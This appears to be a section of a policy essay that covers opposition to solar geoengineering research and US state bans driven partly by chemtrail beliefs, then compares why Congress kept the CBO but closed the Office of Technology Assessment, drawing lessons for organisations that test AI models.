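- Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, ran a field experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned about aerosol injection did more to reduce emissions than those who did not.
- Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax. Information about geoengineering made them significantly more likely to support it.
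- Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and measured their support for a large American environmental group. Mentioning geoengineering made little difference compared with ordinary messages about the climate.
- Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) had groups play a game in which members could cooperate to limit climate damage, and varied how effective and how certain geoengineering was. The option generally increased cooperation on cutting emissions.

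These results resemble the finding that headlines about extinction do not make people less worried about AI's present harms. Legal Planet suggests that people who hear of a plan to dim the sun conclude that climate change must be worse than they thought. If so, the effect depends on the idea being shocking and could fade as people get used to it. None of these experiments followed people through years of news about a technology that governments were preparing to use. The Facebook study found an exception for extreme messengers and framings, which are common in politics.

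A larger gap is that the experiments tested members of the public, while the critics worry mainly about companies and governments. An oil company trying to delay a carbon tax has to persuade only a few legislators, and it can use geoengineering as an argument even if most voters find the idea alarming. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on Wagner's website, calls crowding out "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will exploit it.

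As of spring 2025 there was little sign of this, and a Legal Planet post described it as puzzling that fossil fuel interests had said almost nothing about the subject. But in July 2026 a former adviser to Trump argued openly that support for the research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, according to Hiar's *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (2026). This is closer to what the critics fear than anything the experiments measured, though it is one adviser's pitch and not a policy. Researchers could test the concern better by comparing lobbying records and votes on climate laws from before and after politicians began to take geoengineering seriously.

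### Chemtrails and state bans

Opposition on the right has a different history. Believers in "chemtrails" think the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that a government or secret organisation sprays to poison people or control the weather. The trails are ice crystals that form when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. About one American in ten believes the theory. When scientists proposed spraying particles into the stratosphere, believers took the proposal as confirmation.

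The New York Times (2024) traces the campaign for state bans to Rhode Island in 2014, when Karen MacBeth, a state representative, introduced a bill to fine or imprison anyone who knowingly engaged in geoengineering. MacBeth filed the bill repeatedly, but it never came to a vote. The campaign gained strength after June 2023, when the Biden White House published a research agenda that Congress had requested. Distrust of experts after the pandemic also strengthened it. In E&E News' *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering*, Craig Segall, an environmental policy consultant, described the bills' supporters as generally the same people who promote chemtrail theories and oppose vaccines. Segall is not neutral. He and Hester have since proposed that states license experiments instead of banning them.

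Tennessee passed the first ban in 2024, prohibiting the release of chemicals into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight. Florida followed in 2025 and made violations a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. It also required public airports to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and set up a website where citizens could report suspicious activity in the sky. Governor Ron DeSantis supported the ban but not the theories about mind control, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hester and Segall report that Florida has documented no violations. Louisiana also passed a ban in 2025.

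In Congress, Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced the Clear Skies Act, which would have criminalized weather modification and solar geoengineering nationwide. It did not become law.

Some supporters of the bans have a reasonable concern that doesn't depend on believing in chemtrails. Hester and Segall describe legislators who object to anyone altering the weather over people's farms and homes without their consent. The Saami Council made a similar complaint about SCoPEx.

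Most of the bills have failed. Hester and Segall count 133 in 38 states since 2023, and only three, in Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana, became outright bans. One reason is that many would also prohibit cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground generators release silver iodide to increase rain or snow. Western states have used it for decades, and farmers want it. In February 2026 the Wyoming House rejected a ban by 38 votes to 24, while a bill allowing continued cloud seeding moved forward (Wyoming Public Media, 2026).

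The Trump administration has tried to satisfy people who believe in chemtrails without endorsing their theory. In 2025 the EPA published a web page explaining that contrails are not a secret spraying programme. It also demanded records from Make Sunsets, and the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, accused the company's balloons of "polluting the air we breathe". Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* pointed out that Zeldin had announced 31 actions to loosen environmental rules a month before the demand.

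### What stopped and what grew

The table shows the best-known projects that opponents stopped. It draws on Legal Planet, the Federation of American Scientists and McBride's *Bipartisan Backlash Against Geoengineering and Carbon Removal in the United States* (2025).

| Project | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx, Sweden | The Saami Council and environmental groups | Flight called off in 2021, project ended in 2024 |
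| Test of reflective silica particles, Alaska | Alaska Native leaders, who protested in 2022 | Paused indefinitely |
| Make Sunsets' balloons, Mexico | The Mexican government, which had not given permission | Government announced a ban, and the company moved to the United States |
| Cloud brightening, Alameda, California | The city council, unanimously, in 2024 | Stopped |

Local communities, indigenous groups and environmentalists stopped these experiments. Conservatives passed state bans, but neither the bans nor conservative politicians ended any of the projects. Florida's ban could stop little because nobody in the state was doing what it prohibited.

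Researchers from the University of Washington set up the test in Alameda without telling the city's politicians or residents well in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the city council voted against the test because of this secrecy rather than because it opposed geoengineering. The Federation supports research, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but if it is right, better consultation might have saved the experiment. Consultation would not have satisfied the Saami Council, which wanted the whole technology stopped.

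Funding for the field has grown despite these defeats. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a climate-cooling programme that includes small outdoor experiments. McBride puts British funding at £57 million or more. The Environmental Defense Fund committed millions of dollars to research in 2024, and in October 2025 the start-up Stardust raised $60 million from investors who expect governments to pay for the technology one day.

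Attitudes had also begun to change by autumn 2026. Hiar's *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (2026) cites a former United Nations official who said in September that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were privately considering the technology. In October more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field becoming more public but still deeply divided over money and governance. By then the United Nations had acknowledged that the world could not keep warming below 1.5°C. Joshua Elliott, whose organisation ran the meeting, told Heatmap that Trump's second election had been another "nail in the coffin" for existing climate plans.

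The defeats may have affected who does the research. SCoPEx had an advisory committee and answered its critics in public, whereas a start-up with private investors can avoid both. The opposition to SCoPEx may not have caused the growth of private companies, since investors had their own reasons to expect demand. But groups that want public control over the technology have had more success opposing a university than opposing private companies.

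### One remedy, two campaigns

In the example of the hundred votes, suppose the 40 members on the right and the 35 on the left all prefer a ban on outdoor experiments to leaving researchers alone. The ban would pass by 75 to 25. This majority would be more stable than one against an agency, because neither side would have to fear what the other might replace the agency with.

American legislators have not voted this way. Hester and Segall found that progressive legislators have generally neither introduced nor supported the bans. In Tennessee, Democrats proposed joke amendments, according to The New York Times. The right is divided. Republicans held 56 of the 62 seats in the Wyoming House, so at least 32 of them must have voted against the ban there. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 40 of them on the right, a ban would lose by 75 votes to 25 if 15 members on the right wanted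 to protect cloud seeding and the left refused to support a bill it associated with chemtrails.

This is partly because the left's strongest opponents of geoengineering work in campaign groups and universities and have few seats in state legislatures. Democratic politicians are closer to the Environmental Defense Fund, which wants research. The two campaigns also want different kinds of ban. Hands Off Mother Earth, an environmental campaign that supports the non-use agreement, wants the United Nations to uphold a ban, according to Geoengineering Monitor. But many believers in chemtrails suspect international organisations of trying to control the weather. Supporters of the non-use agreement want a ban partly to protect emission cuts, which many of the Republicans behind the state bills oppose.

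Some people connect the two sides. *The Rise of Green MAGA* (Buck 2024) recounts that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former environmental lawyer who became Trump's health secretary, said on his podcast that geoengineering was "probably as dangerous to us as climate change itself". Legal Planet describes a convergence between the populist right and the green left, and notes that a website promoting the state bills links to campaigns against genetically modified crops and compulsory vaccination. When the EPA demanded information from Make Sunsets, the left-leaning outlet Jezebel called it a case of the "worst person you know" making a great point, in *EPA Demands Info From Scuzzy Solar Geoengineering Startup*. These accounts show agreement rather than cooperation, as none describes the Saami Council or the non-use campaign drafting bills or lobbying with the sponsors of state bans.

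Opponents can stop a single project without cooperating. SCoPEx met indigenous opposition in the United States, moved to Sweden and met it again. Stopping the whole field is much harder, because researchers need only one government that will let them work. Similarly, Legal Planet notes that the state bans would not stop anyone from spraying the stratosphere from elsewhere at a suitable latitude. Britain is already paying for experiments, and Alaska is moving from proposed bans towards permits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

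Competition between countries could make a worldwide ban even harder to achieve. Lazard argues in *Planetary Power* (2026) that governments and companies increasingly treat geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic advantage. A government that suspects a rival of developing the technology has a reason to continue its own research, even if many citizens on both the left and the right would prefer a ban.

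## Two advisers to Congress: the Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress set up two offices of expert advisers in the early 1970s, when many members distrusted President Nixon's officials and wanted facts of their own. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972, reported on the likely effects of new technologies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), created in 1974, estimates what bills would cost. Experts who work for Congress have a single customer, which can close their office by leaving it out of a spending bill, whereas geoengineering researchers who meet a ban in one country can look for another that allows their work. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. CBO still operates, although it has angered both parties far more often than OTA did.

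### The Budget Office's unwelcome estimates

When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the federal budget with and without it and publishes the difference. Congress's rules limit how much new laws may add to deficits, so a high estimate can force a bill's sponsors to shrink it or find money elsewhere. CBO says that it serves every committee, but the budget committees first, and makes no policy recommendations (Congressional Budget Office, 2026).

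Complaints about CBO usually come from the party with the most ambitious bill. In 1994 CBO decided that the compulsory premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents present the plan as a huge expansion of government. In 2009 its director told senators that the Democrats' health bills would not slow the growth of federal health spending. Republicans were angry in 2017, when CBO estimated that their plans to repeal the resulting law would increase the number of uninsured people by more than 20 million. They were angry again in 2025, when it estimated that Trump's main tax and spending bill would add trillions of dollars to deficits.

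In July 2017 some House Republicans tried to shrink the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Scott Perry proposed reducing its budget from $48.5 million to $23 million, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *A Dangerous Effort to Undermine the Work of the Congressional Budget Office*. Morgan Griffith proposed abolishing the division that writes the cost estimates and dismissing its 89 employees. A third amendment, from Mark Meadows, would have dismissed the same employees and told CBO to collect estimates from four think tanks instead, according to a letter to the House on the website of R Street (2017), a free-market think tank. The four would often have disagreed, so someone would still have had to choose which estimate to use.

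Perry's amendment failed 314 to 107, and Griffith's failed 309 to 116. Griffith had complained that CBO's predictions were too often "off the mark". Diane Black, the Republican who chaired the budget committee, promised hearings on improving CBO's models but opposed the amendment, according to The Hill's *CBO survives two House amendments targeting funding*. Both parties' leaders on the House tax-writing committee also defended the office, according to Talking Points Memo's *Two Spending Bill Amendments Cut CBO Budget Fail in House*.

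The Daily Torch (2017), a blog that supported Griffith, counted 120 Republicans who joined a unanimous bloc of Democrats against the amendment, so Republicans split 120 to 116. If the Democrats had stayed away because they still resented CBO's 2009 estimates, the amendment would have failed by only four votes. Some of the 116 may have voted for it only because they knew it would fail. Still, the Democrats did defend CBO, setting aside their old complaints once its estimates were hurting Republicans.

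The attacks of 2025 did not reduce CBO's funding either, although Joyce regretted at the time that the budget committees were giving it little support. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, asked for $5.8 million more for 2026 than the $70 million it then received. Congress approved an increase of $4.8 million. In March 2026 Swagel requested a further 2%, which would bring the budget to $76.3 million. Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) reported that no one mentioned the previous year's disputes at a Senate hearing on the request in April.

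CBO still disputes the president's budget figures. Deficits under Trump's latest budget would be $7.7 trillion higher between 2026 and 2036 under CBO's assumptions than under the White House's, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*.

### The closing of the technology office

OTA wrote longer studies, mostly for committee chairs, on subjects such as electricity markets, air pollution and biotechnology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 reports and papers. Six senators and six representatives supervised it, half of them from each party. In its last full year it had a budget of $21.3 million and could employ up to 143 staff, who relied heavily on outside contractors.

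According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, some critics worried from the start that the Office of Technology Assessment would become an "Office of Technology Harassment", hostile to industry. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies always matched the views of the liberal senator Edward Kennedy.

OTA's work on missile defence drew the sharpest attacks. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a professor who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a paper for OTA doubting that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper. They advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage thought the analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 the Republican senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work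 on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

Democrats had milder complaints. Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him its studies were mediocre and repeated other agencies' work. Others complained that OTA was too slow, since a full report could take 18 months or more and might appear after Congress had voted.

Republicans promised smaller government, and in November 1994 they won both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years. The House spending bill for 1996 left OTA out. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the bill, praised OTA's staff but said other agencies could do the same work. Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed keeping a smaller OTA inside the Library of Congress. The votes in the table come from AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the Congressional Record's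 *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) and COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

| Date in 1995 | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | House | Change a Democratic plan to save OTA into Houghton's plan, with $15 million | Passed, 228–201 |
| 21 June | House | Add Houghton's plan to the spending bill | Failed, 213–214 |
| 22 June | House | Add Houghton's plan, voting again | Passed, 220–204 |
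| 22 June | House | Give CBO an extra $1.1 million | Passed, 260–159 |
| 20 July | Senate | Set aside an amendment to save OTA | Passed, 54–45 |

The House voted again on 22 June because Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote the night before. About 30 Republicans and nearly all the Democrats then voted to keep OTA. Bernie Sanders, at that time a member of the House, voted against it, perhaps because the money would have come from the rest of the Library of Congress. (The Congressional Research Service's history says that Houghton's amendment failed, but the Congressional Record shows that it passed.)

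The rescue lasted five weeks, until negotiators from the two chambers agreed on 27 July to close OTA, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. They accepted the view of the Democratic senator Harry Reid that OTA was "a luxury".

### Neutrality as a way to survive

OTA had spent years trying to stay out of party politics. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) explains this as a strategy. An adviser to a president has one boss, who rewards loyalty. Congress has two chambers, two parties and dozens of committees, and an adviser who pleases one group may soon have to ask its rivals for money. Congress's experts therefore have a selfish reason to be neutral, whatever their private opinions. The book has separate chapters on OTA's neutrality between parties and between committees.

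OTA's behaviour fits this account. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA made recommendations in its first assessment but afterwards set out options and their likely consequences instead. When Congress was debating air pollution law in the late 1980s, staff from both sides of a committee could ask OTA how a provision would affect a particular state.

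The strategy earned OTA some credit for neutrality, at least inside Congress. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one closer to the centre-left, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. In 1995 this reputation won OTA votes from both parties, but not enough to save it.

The historian Gregory Kunkle, whom Cato Unbound also quotes, argued in 1995 that OTA had to avoid controversies to seem unbiased, and so risked "becoming invisible". *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the same year, argues that OTA's answers to its first critics limited how it could respond to the threat of abolition. Because OTA had promised not to take sides, it was badly placed to campaign for itself.

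Cato Unbound suggests that OTA might have survived if it had been less neutral and won the protection of one party. The House vote of 22 June makes this doubtful. The Democrats were the party most likely to protect OTA, but they were in the minority and voted for it almost unanimously anyway. A partisan OTA could hardly have gained more Democratic votes, and it would probably have lost the 30 or so Republican votes it needed for a majority.

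CBO is a harder test for Bimber's account. Like OTA, it refuses to recommend policies, so neutrality cannot explain why only one of the offices survived. CBO also cannot avoid controversy, because it has to estimate the cost of the most disputed bills. It stays neutral by applying the same methods to both parties' bills, which regularly annoys whichever party is trying to pass one. Its neutrality probably still helps it. Black could hope to improve CBO's models in 2017, but she would have had less reason to try if she had thought its analysts were working for the Democrats.

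### Why one office was harder to close

On 22 June 1995, the House voted on OTA and, half an hour later, on extra money for CBO. The two votes come close to a natural experiment. According to the roll calls, about nine in ten of the members who voted against OTA voted for the CBO money.

Republicans needed CBO to make one of their own laws work. Earlier that year Congress had passed a law to discourage federal bills that impose costs on state and local governments without funding them. If CBO estimates that such a bill would cost those governments more than $50 million, members can formally object to it. Tom Davis, a Republican, warned that without CBO's estimates the law would "have no teeth". Even the Democrat leading the opposition to the amendment thought CBO needed more money, but he objected to taking it from a centre for American folk culture.

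No procedure depended on OTA in this way. A committee could pass a bill on air pollution without an OTA report, and often had to because the report was not ready. Bimber, as quoted by Cato Unbound, wrote that OTA's contribution was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other agencies serving Congress.

CBO may also be safe because each party expects to need it in opposition. Suppose a party that closes CBO gains 10 points in each year it controls Congress, because its bills pass more easily. Suppose it loses 15 points in each year out of power, because it can no longer show what the other side's bills cost. A party that expects to be in control half the time would lose 2.5 points a year on average by closing the office. One that expects control four years out of five would gain 5. The protection therefore depends on elections that either party can lose. Control of the House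 changed four times between 2006 and 2022, which gave both parties reason to be careful. But 116 Republicans voted for Griffith's amendment, so such foresight is far from universal.

OTA had less of this protection. Its main users were committee chairs, and the Democrats among them lost those positions after the 1994 election. Blair says about a third of the new Congress's members were newcomers who did not know what OTA was. House Republicans had also watched it work mainly for Democrats since its creation, because Democrats had held every committee chair in the House.

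Blair thinks symbolism mattered too. OTA took about 1% of the money Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved little, but Republicans could say they had abolished a whole agency. They were making real cuts elsewhere, including a third of the House's committee staff, according to the Congressional Record (1995). Symbolism better explains why they wanted to abolish a small agency than why they chose OTA, since CBO's budget was only slightly larger.

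Revenge over missile defence is a weaker explanation. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) blames OTA's end on "a political grudge", but Blair, who worked there, doubts that the missile reports were the main cause. OTA's budget kept growing after Helms's attack and peaked in 1992, adjusted for inflation. Curt Weldon, one of the Republicans who defended OTA in 1995, was a leading supporter of missile defence. The grudge may have done more to prevent OTA's return than to cause its end. Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it was biased, according to a 2004 article quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

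Congress could revive OTA simply by funding it, because the law that created it is still in force. In July 2019 a bipartisan House committee unanimously recommended doing so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*. The House approved $6 million, but the final spending law included none of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of the same work. It completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and then set up a larger office for them. Congress evidently wanted such advice but could wait years for it, while waiting that long for cost estimates would require it to change how it passes laws.

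### What a research field could copy

A research field cannot adopt neutrality as OTA did, because nobody can order its members to stop recommending policies. AI safety includes campaigners whose purpose is to change the law. But a single organisation that tests AI models could publish its findings and leave others to decide what to do, much as CBO does when it estimates a bill's cost. Outsiders may still not distinguish it from the campaigners. METR tests models, yet it was among the main targets of the online attacks in September 2026, alongside campaigners and donors.

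Such an organisation would be better protected if companies and officials needed its work. If a law required an independent test before a company could release a powerful model, companies would want testers who could do the work on time, and officials of both parties would want someone to explain what had gone wrong after an accident. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire in December 2026 do not yet have this protection, because the agreement is voluntary.

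Even a law requiring the tests would protect the testing more than the people who now do it. Packard argued that other agencies could take over OTA's work, and a government that disliked AI safety researchers could likewise give the tests to its own engineers. The Trump administration has already dropped the word "safety" from an institute's name while keeping much of the testing. Researchers who mainly want the tests done could accept being replaced if the new testers are competent and free to report bad results.

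A field is also harder to close than an office with one source of money. A Senate vote of 54 to 45 helped to close OTA, but no such vote could close every university group, non-profit and company team that works on AI safety in several countries. These groups could still lose their influence over Congress, which has no legal duty to listen to them. OTA's staff also found other work. Blair spent 20 years at the National Academies, which also advise Congress, and says that the Academies may have struggled even more than OTA to finish reports on time.
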